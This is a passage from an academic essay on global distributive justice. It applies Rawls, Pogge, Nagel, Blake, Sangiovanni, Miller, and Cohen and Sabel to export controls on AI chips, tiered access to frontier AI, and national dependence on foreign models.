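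These representatives want to protect their people's independence, security, territory, culture and institutions, and the well-being of its citizens. They also care about its self-respect, so they insist that other peoples recognise it as an equal. Rawls argues that they would accept eight principles, which he takes largely from existing international law:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and must respect one another's freedom.
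2. They keep their treaties.
3. They are equal, and are parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. They do not intervene in each other's affairs.
5. They may fight in self-defence but may not start a war for other reasons.
6. They honour human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They assist peoples whose unfavourable conditions prevent them from having a just or decent political system.

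Unlike the citizens' representatives, who compare rival theories of justice, the peoples' representatives discuss only how to interpret the eight principles. They also agree on standards for cooperative organisations, including one for fair trade, a bank that lends to peoples, and a body like the United Nations. Inequalities within these organisations are acceptable if they serve shared ends. For example, a large people may pay more into the bank than a small one and receive more in return.

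### Why there is no global difference principle

Citizens' representatives want as large a share of income and other primary goods as they can get for those they represent. A people, as Rawls understands it, needs only enough wealth to support just or decent institutions and has no claim to more. Suppose two societies are each perfectly just by his domestic standards, but the poorest people in one are worse off than the poorest in the other. Some redistribution between the two could help the poorest of all without making either society less just. A cosmopolitan would favour this redistribution, but Rawls accepts that his law of peoples gives no reason for or against it.

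Rawls reaches this position partly by asking why inequality matters within a country. It can leave the poor in hardship, lead others to treat them as inferiors, and make politics unfair. Between peoples, the duty of assistance deals with the hardship. Rawls thinks citizens of a poorer people have no good reason to feel inferior once they have a decent government of their own, because each people can decide for itself how much wealth matters. Unfair politics remains a serious concern between peoples, but he does not think the remedy is to equalise incomes.

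Rawls also rejects a single original position for all persons for the sake of toleration. He argues that its members would choose equal liberal rights for everyone, and liberal countries would then have to press every decent people to become liberal. He thinks that would deny decent peoples the respect they are due.

Rawls believes that a people's political culture explains its wealth better than its resources do. His examples are Japan, which prospered with few resources, and Argentina, which struggled despite having many.

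In the first example, two well-ordered countries start with the same wealth and population. One industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later, the industrialised country is twice as rich as the other.

In the second example, both countries begin with fast-growing populations and secure the basic elements of equal justice for women. In the first country, women flourish in politics and the economy, and population growth gradually falls to zero. In the other, women freely hold religious and social values that keep population growth high. The first country again ends up twice as rich.

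A global egalitarian principle with no end point would tax the richer country for as long as the gap lasted. Rawls finds this unacceptable in both cases because each people decided freely and is responsible for its choice.

Maffettone (2017), in *Rawls' Duty of Assistance*, argues that these examples belong to what Rawls calls ideal theory, and so do not imply that poor countries today have only themselves to blame. The examples describe a world in which every society is already well-ordered and follows the eight principles. This reading protects Rawls from the complaint that many real countries have little control over their economies. But it also means that a government with a lead in AI cannot simply cite the pastoral country to justify the current gap.

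### Declining to build, and finding no one who will sell

Some inequalities in AI could match Rawls's first example closely. Voters in a well-ordered society might debate whether to subsidise data centres and decide to keep the land and electricity for other uses, while a neighbouring country builds them and becomes twice as rich. If the neighbour trades fairly and leaves the first country's institutions alone, Rawls would see no injustice in the difference, and many people would agree with him.

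Now suppose the first people votes to build. It raises the money and trains the engineers, but a foreign licensing office refuses to let anyone sell it the chips. The gap in wealth may be just as large, but it no longer reflects a choice the people made. Rawls says a people dissatisfied with its wealth can save more or borrow from others. That works only if money can buy what the people lacks, and in this case no one is allowed to sell it the chips.

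Most real cases are less clear than either of these. Rawls makes his two countries the same size, but a country of five million people might be unable to afford the largest clusters of chips, even if its voters wanted them. He would probably say that being small is no injustice, and that small peoples can borrow or pool their efforts. Timing is a harder problem for him. A government that spent little on computing in 2015 did not choose to do without frontier AI, because hardly anyone foresaw it.

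Pogge's replies to the country examples apply here. In *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, he accepts that a self-governing people should bear more of the results of its decisions than outsiders do, but denies that it must always bear all of them. Luck may have affected the results, and some of the people who bear them had no part in the decision. Countries often soften even self-inflicted losses at home, for instance through bankruptcy law.

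The other reply is that the harm a bad decision does depends on the rules in force. Parents who borrow unwisely can condemn their children to forced labour where the law allows debt bondage, but the same mistake harms the children far less where the law guarantees every child schooling and health care. The harm from coming late to AI likewise depends on the rules for selling chips. On an open market, a country that waited might fall a few years behind and then buy the chips it needs to enter the field. If the leading countries stop selling, the same decision may shut it out for good. The leaders would then be partly responsible for how much the delay harmed the country, even though they did not cause the delay.

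### Assistance with a target and a cut-off

The eighth principle is the only one that directly requires well-ordered peoples to give help, and it covers only burdened societies. These lack the political traditions, skills and know-how, and often the material and technological resources, needed to become well-ordered. The duty is to help each one reach the point where it can run its own affairs under just or decent institutions, and it ends there even if the society is still poor. Rawls compares this with saving for future generations, which he thinks justice requires only until a society has secured just institutions.

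Rawls doubts that money alone will achieve much. He cites the economist Amartya Sen, whose study of four famines found that the main failure was in how governments distributed and supplemented the available food. Rawls therefore stresses advice and human rights, especially women's rights, and allows donors to make assistance conditional on respect for those rights. He rules out force as a means of assistance.

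Rawls's duty of assistance suggests that governments leading in AI should share tools and skills that help a burdened society govern itself. They might supply models that help officials keep land records, collect taxes or run clinics, and train local people to maintain them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, well-ordered peoples might fulfil the duty as much through know-how and institutional help as through money. The leading governments would not have to help anyone build frontier AI, because a society can have honest courts and a decent government without it.

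The target of assistance could become more demanding as technology changes. If criminals with AI could break into any poorly defended tax office or hospital, a government might need strong defensive models just to keep basic services running. Assistance would then have to include those models, but it would still stop once the government could protect its services, because claims based on basic needs are, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say, "capped".

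Rawls insists that help should leave a society able to manage its own affairs, so the form of that help also matters. A ministry that relies on a foreign model can lose access to it overnight, as users of Fable 5 did in June 2026. Models run on the ministry's own machines, by staff trained to maintain them, would serve Rawls's aim better, provided the machines and models were secure.

Maffettone thinks the duty of assistance asks too much, since well-ordered peoples would have to reshape the political institutions of every burdened society, which is more than most cosmopolitans demand. Maffettone's alternative concentrates on human rights and offers incentives for reform. Kamminga (2018), in *The Internal-Rawlsian Unsustainability of Rawls's Duty of Assistance*, argues that Rawls never justifies the duty at all. Rawls compares it to saving for future generations, but saving benefits a people's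 own descendants, so the comparison cannot explain why a people must help strangers. Kamminga would keep a right to assist and a duty to repair injustices, but no general duty to help. On that view, a country with frontier AI would owe a burdened society nothing unless it had wronged that society.

Rawls says that well-ordered peoples want to live in a world where every society follows the law of peoples. That gives them a reason to help, but Kamminga is right that wanting a result does not by itself create a duty to bring it about.

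Even if the duty to assist burdened societies is sound, it does not apply to Poland, Portugal or Switzerland, which the American AI Diffusion Rule put in its middle tier. Maffettone points out that being poor does not make a society burdened, and these three are neither poor nor burdened. Any complaint they had must rest on another part of Rawls's theory.

### Where Rawls's principles count against two tiers

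Rawls's third principle, that peoples are equal and are parties to the agreements that bind them, is the obvious basis for objecting to the Diffusion Rule, which gave each country a position it had not agreed to. But the United States could answer that the rule bound exporters, and that no people has a right to buy whatever another people makes. The principle counts more clearly against a treaty whose members tried to stop outsiders from building frontier AI at home, because the members would be claiming to bind countries that never joined.

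Rawls's standards for trade apply more directly to chips. He argues that peoples who did not know whether their economies were large or small would agree to keep markets free and competitive. In this argument, he assumes that the larger and richer nations will not try to monopolise a market or form a cartel. A few governments that control the supply of advanced chips, and ration them to keep their own companies ahead, are acting much like a monopoly or cartel.

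Only one of the two reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security gave for its rule passes this test. A representative who did not know whether they spoke for Malaysia or the United States could accept strict rules against theft and diversion, because every people gains from them, but would have no reason to accept a rule meant to preserve an American lead. The rule of November 2026 also does badly on this test, because it favours American companies over local ones in the five countries it added.

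The test allows some unequal arrangements. If training frontier AI at many sites made theft much more likely, peoples might agree to only a few secure ones, much as they accept unequal contributions to a common bank. Belfield's chips agreement would have a good chance of passing, because any state that regulated its developers could join. His proposed partnership under American leadership would be less likely to pass, because representatives who did not know which people they spoke for would want to know why one country should lead, how the others would share in the results, and who could change the arrangement later.

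Rawls also holds that inequality is unjust when it has unjust effects on relations among peoples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gap so deep that poorer peoples could no longer negotiate treaties as equals. It adds that Rawls would have thought this unlikely among well-ordered peoples, who are content with what they have. Dependence on AI could make it more likely. If one government's hospitals, banks and army ran on models that another government could switch off, the second government could threaten to do so in a dispute about fishing or tariffs, even if the dependent country were rich.

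A formal ranking might also damage a people's self-respect in a way that Rawls's remarks about wealth do not cover. Within a society, he warns against conventions that rank people and require deference. A treaty that permanently classed some well-ordered peoples as unfit to build frontier AI would impose a similar hierarchy on countries. This objection would apply much less to a certificate that any country could earn by securing its data centres.

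### Self-defence, outlaw states and the nuclear remark

Rawls is far less accommodating towards outlaw states, which he says well-ordered peoples do not tolerate. He allows these peoples to go to war when they sincerely and reasonably believe that an outlaw state's expansion seriously endangers their safety. He also allows them to criticise such a state publicly, deny it economic and other assistance, and keep it out of cooperative schemes. These measures would easily include refusing to sell advanced chips to a government that would use them to attack its neighbours.

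Rawls's brief remark on nuclear weapons seems to go further in favour of two tiers. He thinks liberal and decent peoples could effectively ban such weapons among themselves, since they have no reason to fight each other. But he argues that while outlaw states exist, well-ordered peoples must keep a few to deter those states and stop them from acquiring their own. He leaves how best to do this to experts, and treats whether anyone may ever use the weapons as a separate moral question.

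The passage supports keeping dangerous technology from outlaw states. It does not specify which well-ordered peoples should hold the weapons, or allow the strong ones to deny them to the rest as a privilege. So it does not defend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states by whether they had tested a device before 1967. By extension, a few well-ordered peoples might hold the most dangerous AI systems on behalf of all, but only if well-ordered peoples agreed to the arrangement.

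Barring a well-ordered people from building frontier AI also requires a stronger justification than barring it from building nuclear weapons. A peaceful world could give up nuclear weapons and lose nothing, but it would want to keep AI systems that help to find medicines or raise incomes. A people barred from building such systems therefore loses something that it would not lose under a ban on nuclear weapons.

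Rawls's line between well-ordered peoples and outlaw states does not match the American tiers. A defender of the bottom tier could appeal to his account of outlaw states, but would have to show that each of the tier's twenty-three countries deserved the label. That argument cannot justify the restrictions on Portugal and Switzerland. Having frontier AI also does not prove that a country is well-ordered. Rawls says that a liberal society that fights for wealth, resources or empire becomes an outlaw state. He also wants well-ordered peoples to form their policy towards outlaw states through common institutions, whereas a single government decided on the Diffusion Rule.

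### Pogge's charge of incoherence

Pogge argues that Rawls reaches his conclusions about global justice only by changing his method, and that he has no good reason for the change. Rawls counts only the interests of individuals when he considers justice within a society, but only the interests of peoples in the second original position. Yet liberal and decent societies both care how well their members live. If their representatives gave even slight weight to individuals' economic prospects, Pogge argues, they would prefer world economic rules that reduce inequality to rules that increase it.

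Rawls's principles for a single society also provide a standard for judging institutions, so citizens can use them to redesign their economy when circumstances change. His eight principles for peoples are fixed rules of conduct. They require peoples to keep their agreements but provide no standard for judging the economic order that those agreements gradually create.

Rawls himself warns that, within a country, many agreements that each seem fair can add up to an unfair society. Pogge thinks the same happens between countries. He imagines a world like ours in which every society is well-ordered and the rich ones, with 15 per cent of the world's people and 82 per cent of its output, all fulfil their duty of assistance. The rich societies would still use their bargaining power to write the treaties on trade, patents and investment in their own favour, and the gains would give them more power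 in the next negotiation. The duty of assistance would keep the poor from falling below a minimum, but it would not make the terms fair.

Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier country could make such a bargain by signing an agreement with the United States that doubled its quota of chips. If two well-ordered peoples had made that agreement, it would have formally met Rawls's second and third principles, since both would have consented to it and been bound by it. But the United States controlled the chips and had created the shortage it was offering to relieve, so the other country's consent would be weak evidence that the terms were fair.

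In *A Poggean passport for fairness*, Nili defends Rawls against the charge of incoherence by reading *A Theory of Justice* differently from Pogge. Pogge treats it mainly as a theory about economic shares and bargaining power, which could apply to any social system, including the whole world. Nili emphasises Rawls's debt to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. On this reading, people need others to recognise them as equals, and in a just society institutions provide this recognition by publicly affirming their equal rights. Rawls wrote that self-respect rests on this affirmation and not on a person's share of income.

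If that is the heart of the theory, the difference principle applies to the relationship between citizens and the democratic government they share. No world government has that relationship with everyone, so Rawls can consistently reject a global difference principle. He does not abandon individuals by representing peoples, because belonging to a people gives individuals institutions that affirm their rights. Nili claims only that this reading is as plausible as Pogge's, and concedes that *The Law of Peoples* fails as a guide to foreign policy because the actual world is too different from the one it describes.

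The defence works well against the demand for a global difference principle, but less well against the point about bargaining, which does not depend on treating the world as one society. Rawls accepts in a footnote that market dealings among peoples will not stay fair unless fair background conditions are maintained across generations. He also says that peoples must correct any "unjustified distributive effects" of their cooperation. Pogge objects that Rawls never explains how to recognise these effects. Kamminga, who finds global egalitarian principles implausible, makes the same criticism.

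Rawls gives the beginnings of an answer when he says that the law of peoples requires of other societies only what they can reasonably grant without accepting "a position of inferiority or domination". Applied to agreements about AI, this test would allow large differences in wealth. But it would rule out an agreement under which a well-ordered people could buy chips only by promising never to compete with the seller's own AI companies, unless the seller's reason for requiring that promise was one it would accept if it were the buyer.

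## Statism and nationalism: distributive duties stop at the border

Rawls says little about why sharing a state should make inequality a matter of justice, but other philosophers who agree with his conclusion have tried to explain it. Some point to the state's power to force its members to obey, some to what those members do for one another, and some to nationhood. All of them favour limiting inequality within a country, so they have to explain why a nurse in Ohio has a claim on other Americans that the nurse in Jakarta does not have.

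Their arguments predate frontier AI, so applying them to chips and models requires inference. Each philosopher's reason for stopping distributive duties at the border determines which foreigners have a claim. A foreign researcher living in San Francisco may have a claim even when a Taiwanese chip engineer and the Indonesian nurse do not.

### Nagel: laws made in the members' name

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the most restrictive version in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005). His argument runs as follows:

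1. It is not unjust in itself that some people are luckier than others, even in where they are born. Nobody has a general duty to even out everyone's prospects.
2. A state makes laws that shape its members' economic lives, and it forces them to comply. Most members never chose to join and cannot easily leave.
3. The state makes these laws in its members' name. It treats them as joint authors and expects them to accept its authority even when they disagree with a decision.
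4. Members are therefore answerable to one another for what the laws do. If the laws leave some of them worse off for arbitrary reasons, such as the class they were born into, those members can ask why they should go on accepting the laws. Only an answer that treats them as equals will do.
5. No institution makes law for everyone in the world in everyone's name, so nobody has this claim against humanity as a whole.

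Nagel also follows Thomas Hobbes in thinking that justice needs a sovereign. Even well-meaning people cannot keep economic rules fair unless each can count on the others to comply, and Nagel thinks only a power that enforces the law can give them that assurance.

Nagel's first step appeals to some libertarians, though he did not intend it to. *Indifference to the World* (2005), a hostile libertarian review in the Mises Review, argues that his article shows Rawls's philosophy to rest on an unfounded premise. If luck creates no claims between strangers, a libertarian can ask why it should create any between citizens. Nagel answers in the fourth step that luck becomes a matter of justice when a law that people are supposed to have made together turns it into an advantage.

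Nagel applies the argument to immigration. Border guards use force against the people they turn away, but nobody asks those people to accept the immigration law as their own. Nagel concludes that the state need only respect their basic rights. A licensing officer in Washington who refuses to let a Malaysian company buy chips is in much the same position. Nagel's conclusion does not depend on whether the refusal counts as coercion, because the officer does not claim to act in the company's name. On this view, the company would have no grounds to call its share of the chips unjust.

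Foreigners who live in the United States have a better case. Anthropic's foreign employees there pay American taxes, and the government expects them to respect American law, yet the directive of June 2026 treated them like customers abroad. They cannot vote, so it is debatable whether American law is made in their name. But Nagel does not make voting a condition, and by his argument they seem to have at least part of the claim citizens have.

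### Blake: coercion and relative shares

Michael Blake, who used the example of Atlantis against views like Caney's, also starts from the state's use of force but drops the condition about acting in people's name. The argument in Blake's *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) is based on autonomy, a person's ability to shape their own life. Sangiovanni (2016), in *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?*, reduces it to five steps:

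1. Coercion violates autonomy, so it is wrong unless something justifies it.
2. Whoever coerces people owes them a special justification.
3. A state coerces its subjects on a vast scale, by enforcing rules about what they may own, how they may acquire and transfer it, and much else.
4. It therefore owes the people who must live under these rules a justification of the distribution that results. It does not owe this to anyone else.
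5. To succeed, the justification has to meet a demanding standard of equality. People at the bottom could reasonably reject the rules if a different set would have left them better off.

The last two steps explain why relative shares matter. The state's laws determine who owns a data centre and how much of its profit goes in tax. The state chooses these laws from many possible sets, each of which would make different people rich, and enforces them. A poor citizen can therefore ask why the state chose this set, and telling her that she has enough to eat does not answer her question.

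The nurse in Jakarta cannot put that question to the US Congress, because American tax and property law does not govern her life in the same way. Blake still thinks that, as a matter of justice, she and everyone else in the world have a claim to the basic conditions of an autonomous life, which are the mental capacity to make choices, an adequate range of options, and freedom from domination. On his view, states must support governments that cannot secure these conditions for their people, and must not undermine democracies abroad.

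People can have an adequate range of options without a frontier data centre in their country, so Blake's view does not support a general claim to frontier capacity. But a government would be dominating another country, and undermining its democracy, if it threatened to switch off the other country's models unless that country's parliament repealed a law.

Sangiovanni doubts Blake's claim that coercion explains why citizens owe each other equality. In an example from 2007, terrorists disable the police and army of a just state, and for several years nobody can enforce its laws. Most citizens still obey the courts and pay their taxes out of solidarity. Some rich people then propose ending the high taxes that keep incomes fairly equal, arguing that nobody is being coerced anymore. Most readers will think the rich are wrong, and if they are, the duty of equality does not depend on coercion.

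Blake has replied that such a society is very unlikely to exist, and that its citizens would still face an implicit threat of losing the law's protection. The first point is weak because the example only needs to isolate one factor. Sangiovanni answers the second by adding to the example that everyone knows nothing will happen to people who stop paying. Even then, it still seems that the rich should pay.

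Another of Sangiovanni's examples raises a more serious problem for the view that equality stops at the border. A man threatens to break a car owner's arm unless she hands over her car. If he only wants her son to have it for a party, the threat is plainly wrong. If he needs it to save ten people from drowning, the threat may be justified, although he is not coercing any of the ten. So a justification for coercing one group can appeal to the interests of another. A state could tell its own poor that it taxes them as it does partly to help even poorer foreigners. Even though a government coerces only the people on its territory, it does not follow that only their shares count.

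*On the surprising implications of coercion theory* argues that if people need coercive law to live autonomous lives, that need already justifies the law, and equal incomes add nothing to the justification. If the need does not fully justify the law, more money cannot make up for the lost freedom, although an equal say in making the law might.

Blake could answer that people who must obey a set of rules are entitled to have those rules serve them in particular. That is plausible, but the answer then relies on the idea that those who keep a system going have a special claim on what it produces, which is close to Sangiovanni's own view.

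### Sangiovanni: a fair return for keeping institutions going

Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, sets out that view, which dates from 2007. Sangiovanni calls it internationalism, because it allows for weaker duties of justice across borders, but it is statist in confining full equality to members of the same state. The argument is this:

1. What people owe one another as a matter of socio-economic justice depends on how they are actually related.
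2. Everyone needs certain collective goods in order to make and carry out a plan of life, above all a stable legal system and market. People who jointly provide these goods owe each other a fair return.
3. Nobody could succeed without them, however talented, so a fair return is an egalitarian share of what the society produces. Someone who contributes slightly more to the institutions is not entitled to a larger share for that reason.
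4. Citizens and residents of a state provide these goods for one another by paying taxes and obeying the law.
5. The global order does not provide them. It lacks the money, courts and officials to sustain any society by itself, and it depends on states.

The contribution in the fourth step can be small. Sangiovanni imagines a minimal state with police, courts and an army but no public schools or health care. Poor citizens there still obey the laws that allow the rich to become and stay rich, and the rich owe them more than continued policing in return. By the same reasoning, a cleaner in Ohio who has never used a chatbot has a claim on the gains of American AI companies.

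But Americans did not build those companies alone. Foreign researchers who live in the United States are the easiest case, because Sangiovanni counts residents as well as citizens. His argument supports the claim of Anthropic's foreign staff there even more clearly than Nagel's does. Employees in other countries mainly sustain the institutions of the countries where they live. Taxpayers abroad often funded the schooling that researchers received before they emigrated, and those taxpayers will never share in American revenue. They have a reasonable complaint, but it looks more like a claim for repayment than a claim to equality with Americans.

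It is harder to say whether Sangiovanni's view gives foreign suppliers an egalitarian claim. The most advanced AI chips come largely from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines. The buyers pay for the chips, but this does not show that they owe nothing more, since rich citizens also pay their workers and, according to Sangiovanni, still owe them an egalitarian share. If Taiwan's courts and power grid failed, American companies would soon run short of chips, so Taiwanese taxpayers help to sustain something those companies rely on. Sangiovanni could reply that an American's personal safety, legal rights and schooling come from American institutions, and that a company's founder needed these before there could be a company to buy chips.

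AI companies also used writing by people abroad as training data. Those people may deserve payment for contributing to the product, but writing a web page does not sustain American courts or markets.

Heaney accepts Sangiovanni's principle but argues that the relevant kind of reciprocity also occurs across borders, in international ownership of capital and some kinds of trade between states, which would create egalitarian duties in those cases. Barry and Valentini, in *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism*, criticise the low standard for contributing. If compliance is enough, foreigners contribute too. For example, they respect borders that shut them out of better-paid labour markets, which protects the opportunities of the people inside. Similarly, foreign companies that respect American patents and pay for licences help make the AI business profitable.

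This is a strong objection to Sangiovanni, who cannot raise the standard for foreigners without also excluding many poor citizens. It probably does not establish full equality across borders, because foreigners help provide only some of the goods on the list. A graded claim fits his theory better, since he already accepts that membership of a body like the European Union creates some distributive duties, though weaker ones than those within a state.

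A claim graded by contribution would not help the people whom cosmopolitans worry about most. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have a better claim to the gains from frontier AI than Indonesia, and the poorest countries, which supply little to the industry, might have almost none.

### Miller: national choices and shared values

The British political theorist David Miller cares about nations more than states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nationalists in this sense hold that national communities give people attachments and an identity, and that members have special obligations to one another. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), Miller gives two main reasons for limiting duties of equality to members of the same nation.

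One is that nations are responsible for their own choices, which he illustrates much as Rawls does. He also argues from incentives, using the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. If the grasshopper can always share the ant's winter store, neither has much reason to fill one. Similarly, a government that could rely on an equal share of other countries' AI revenue would have less reason to train engineers or build power stations.

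Barry and Valentini accept that this is a problem but think egalitarians can deal with it, since the difference principle already allows for incentives within a country. International rules could likewise leave countries enough reason to save and invest. This reply is convincing but incomplete, since Barry and Valentini admit that egalitarians have not worked out what such rules would look like.

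Miller's other argument concerns what equality means:

1. To judge whether two people have equal opportunities, one needs a common measure of what different opportunities are worth.
2. Within a nation, shared values supply the measure.
3. Different nations define and rank goods differently, so no measure is neutral between them.
4. Equality of opportunity therefore has no clear meaning across nations.

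In Miller's example, if schooling takes different forms in two countries, it may be impossible to say which country's children have better opportunities. *Justice for Earthlings* (Miller, 2013) makes this argument part of a wider theory that principles of justice always belong to particular social contexts.

Frontier capacity is no exception, though it may look like one because American officials could count each country's quota in H100s. Giving two countries the same number of chips would not give their people equal opportunities in any sense that both would recognise, because they may value the chips differently. One may see a national AI industry as vital to its independence. The other may want AI in its hospitals but not in its schools, and would gladly trade half its chips for more nurses.

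Simon Caney replies that cultural groups within one country disagree about such things too, and governments still have to adopt some measure. Leif Wenar suggests setting aside the doubtful cases and addressing the inequalities nobody could dispute. These replies seem right. Miller's argument makes it hard to say when two countries are exactly equal, but a country whose companies and hospitals can neither buy chips nor use foreign models is worse off than the United States by almost any standard.

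Miller also makes an exception, arguing that the value of self-determination is a reason to limit global inequality. He shares Pogge's worry that richer nations can use their power to skew later agreements. So a nationalist who values American self-determination should also object when a lead in AI lets the United States dictate another nation's policies. That objection would support giving the weaker nation enough capacity, or enough choice of suppliers, to refuse, but not an equal number of chips.

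### Duties that still cross borders

All of these philosophers think that foreigners matter morally. Nagel writes that "the most basic rights and duties are universal", and accepts a humanitarian duty to help people in desperate need. This duty depends on how badly off people are in absolute terms, so it would be just as strong if everyone else were also poor but still able to help, and it ends when the severe need does. If a cheap diagnostic model could save many lives in a country with few doctors, those who could supply it at little cost would have a duty to do so. That duty would rarely require helping the country build frontier AI, because there are nearly always quicker ways to save lives.

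A state's duty not to harm foreigners is as strong as its duty not to harm its own citizens. A government that lets companies on its territory develop dangerous systems must consider the people abroad whom those systems could hurt. An Indonesian patient who dies because an AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital suffers the same wrong as an American would. So even if statism is right about how income should be shared, it does not permit a state to impose risks on foreigners that it would not impose on its own citizens.

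States must also keep their agreements. If the Diffusion Rule had taken effect and a middle-tier country had signed an agreement to double its quota, that country, unlike its neighbours, would have had a claim to the extra chips. Whether the terms had to be fair is more controversial. Nagel says that justice does not apply to a contract among independent parties pursuing their common interests, so harsh terms would not make a bargain between states unjust.

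The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Blake among the moderates, who accept some principles of international justice. It treats Nagel as the extreme case because he thinks no duties of justice hold outside the state, though he accepts duties of humanity and respect for basic rights there.

Blake and Nagel would disagree about a country where people have enough to eat, but the government is too weak to protect their property or safety and asks for AI tools to run its courts and land registry. Blake would see a claim of justice, because people need working institutions to live autonomously. Nagel would not, and if nobody is in severe need, the humanitarian duty may not apply either.

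In the second case, a prosperous democracy depends on foreign models, and the supplier uses this dependence to extract better and better trade terms. Miller's concern about power applies directly, and Blake could object if the pressure amounted to domination. Nagel would find no injustice as long as the supplier kept its promises and respected basic rights.

A humanitarian duty can still be binding, so whether a duty is classed as humanitarian or as one of justice may make little difference to people who are starving. It matters much more to people above the level of severe need, who can appeal only to justice. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were in that position under the Diffusion Rule, and on Nagel's view they had very little ground for complaint.

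### Rulers who claim nothing and states that refuse to join

In "Nagel's Atlas" (2006), the philosopher A. J. Julius criticised Nagel's condition that a state must act in its subjects' name before it owes them equality. Julius finds this perverse because a government that asks its subjects to accept its laws as their own takes on a heavy burden of justification, while a tyrant who openly rules for his own benefit escapes it. Barry and Valentini agree, and add that the condition puts some of the worst kinds of coercion beyond criticism.

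Nagel has a partial answer, because his condition for duties of distributive justice is easy to meet. He argues that even a colonial power claims more than superior force, because it provides a system of law that it expects its subjects to uphold and presents as serving their interests. Almost every real government does the same, so few tyrants escape these duties. A regime that ruled by terror alone would still violate basic rights, and Nagel can condemn it for that. But he cannot say that it also treats its subjects unjustly by keeping the country's wealth for itself, which is a strange implication of his view.

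The same oddity would arise with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security openly defends its rules as benefiting American security and does not ask Malaysians to regard the rules as their own. An international AI agency would probably claim to act for all humanity. Under Nagel's condition, the agency comes closer to owing Malaysians equal consideration than the Bureau does, even if both prevent the same data centre. Nagel would probably reply that the agency would not owe them equality either, because it would be answerable to governments and would not ask individuals to accept its rules. That reply is consistent, but it leaves the Malaysians with no claim of justice against anyone outside their country.

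Harry's *Nagel's Atlas* (2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber about an early version of Julius's paper, drew two more objections from readers. One reader pointed out that European Union law gives him a right to live in Spain and binds the Spanish courts, although the Union is not a state. The philosopher Chris Bertram thought it silly that justice should be "switched on or off", so that global equality would apply in full on the first day of a world state and not at all the day before. He reads Julius as offering a better view, in which distributive duties grow gradually as people cooperate more across borders. In their reply to Nagel, *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel also look for a position between the extremes.

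Rawls defines the basic structure by its effects on people's lives. Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò's *States Are Not Basic Structures* argues that whether each state has its own basic structure is therefore an empirical question, and that Rawlsians have assumed that it does. Táíwò thinks the history of colonial rule makes this assumption doubtful. The chip industry gives further grounds for doubt, since an American licence may do as much as a decision by the Malaysian government to determine whether a Malaysian engineer has a career in AI. This criticism applies less to Nagel and Blake than to Rawls, because they ask who must obey a state's laws, and it is easier to draw a border around those people than around everyone the laws affect.

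Like the argument from cooperation, statism seems to let powerful states avoid duties by keeping to themselves. On this view, a country that leads in AI has a reason to stay out of any strong international agency and act through its own export office. Nagel himself observes that rich countries want more government at the global level without the obligations that might come with it.

Statists can reply that many duties depend on a relationship and that there is nothing suspicious about declining to enter one. People without children, for example, are not evading the duties of parents. But the comparison fails when a state stays out and keeps its power over the others. A government that rejects a joint agency but still decides who gets chips is exercising control over other states while denying any responsibility for them.

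A better reply is that other duties can require states to create institutions. Blake thinks everyone has a right to political institutions that protect their autonomy, so if some people could have that protection only through an international body, states could not simply refuse to set one up. Miriam Ronzoni similarly argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that philosophers should spend less time on whether a global basic structure already exists and more on whether the way states use their power over each other calls for one. Even Nagel's duty not to harm could require a joint agency, if no single government could stop AI developed on its territory from injuring people elsewhere. But that duty would require an agency only to the extent needed for safety, and would not entitle anyone to an equal share of the benefits.

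Nagel expects that if global justice ever comes, powerful states will probably first create unjust and illegitimate global institutions that suit their own interests, and the people under those institutions will later demand that they become fair, much as subjects did within states. An AI agency that the leading countries designed for themselves could start this process. Barry and Valentini answer that a fairer order might also grow peacefully out of civil society, and that nobody can tell in advance which path is more likely. A country outside the frontier that joins an unfair agency may gain a basis for later demands, but it also helps to make the agency legitimate before anyone has met those demands.

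## Views between the two: fair trade, shared rules and the spread of inventions

Nagel grants foreigners only basic rights and humanitarian claims, while Beitz gives them the same claim to a fair share as fellow citizens. Several philosophers take a position between these two, arguing that trade agreements, common rules or reliance on the same inventions can create duties of justice across borders, though weaker ones than citizens owe each other. Only one of the works defending these views, a 2025 essay, discusses frontier AI, so most of the applications below are inferences.

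### Rules that states cannot realistically refuse

In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel separate two claims that Nagel combines. Weak statism holds that egalitarian justice requires a state. Strong statism adds that without a state, people owe each other nothing beyond a humanitarian minimum. Cohen and Sabel argue against strong statism, which one can reject while still accepting weak statism.

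Their best-known example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules for most international trade. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A country that joins the WTO has to accept its agreements as a package.
2. It may leave, but it would then lose secure access to markets that its people depend on. Everyone knows that leaving is not a real option.
3. If a WTO rule ruins a farmer, it is therefore no answer that the farmer should complain only to the government that signed the agreement. In the words that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, there is a "direct rule-making relationship" between the global body and citizens.
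4. A body that makes rules for people in this way owes them *inclusion*. It must count their interests when it writes the rules and give them reasons. It does not have to secure them equal shares.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export licensing office, differs from the WTO in having no members. This strengthens the argument in one way, because a Malaysian company can escape the Bureau's rules only by doing without advanced chips made with American technology. But the WTO governs something its members do together, whereas the Bureau belongs to one government and gives its orders to exporters. Cohen and Sabel suggest three possible triggers for inclusion, of which only the third clearly covers the Bureau: an institution responsible for distributing some good, an organised scheme of cooperation, or heavy dependence by people in one place on decisions taken in another.

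If the duty does apply, it is modest. The United States would have had to tell Poland why the AI Diffusion Rule put it in the middle tier, listen to its answer, and reconsider if the answer was good. It could still have kept three tiers, but it could not have given the American technological lead as its only reason, because that would have given no weight to the interests of the countries the rule held back.

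Belfield's proposed chips agreement would be closer to the original example, since most states would find its terms as hard to refuse as the WTO's. Inclusion would then give countries with little AI of their own a part in writing the certification standards, as well as a chance to meet them.

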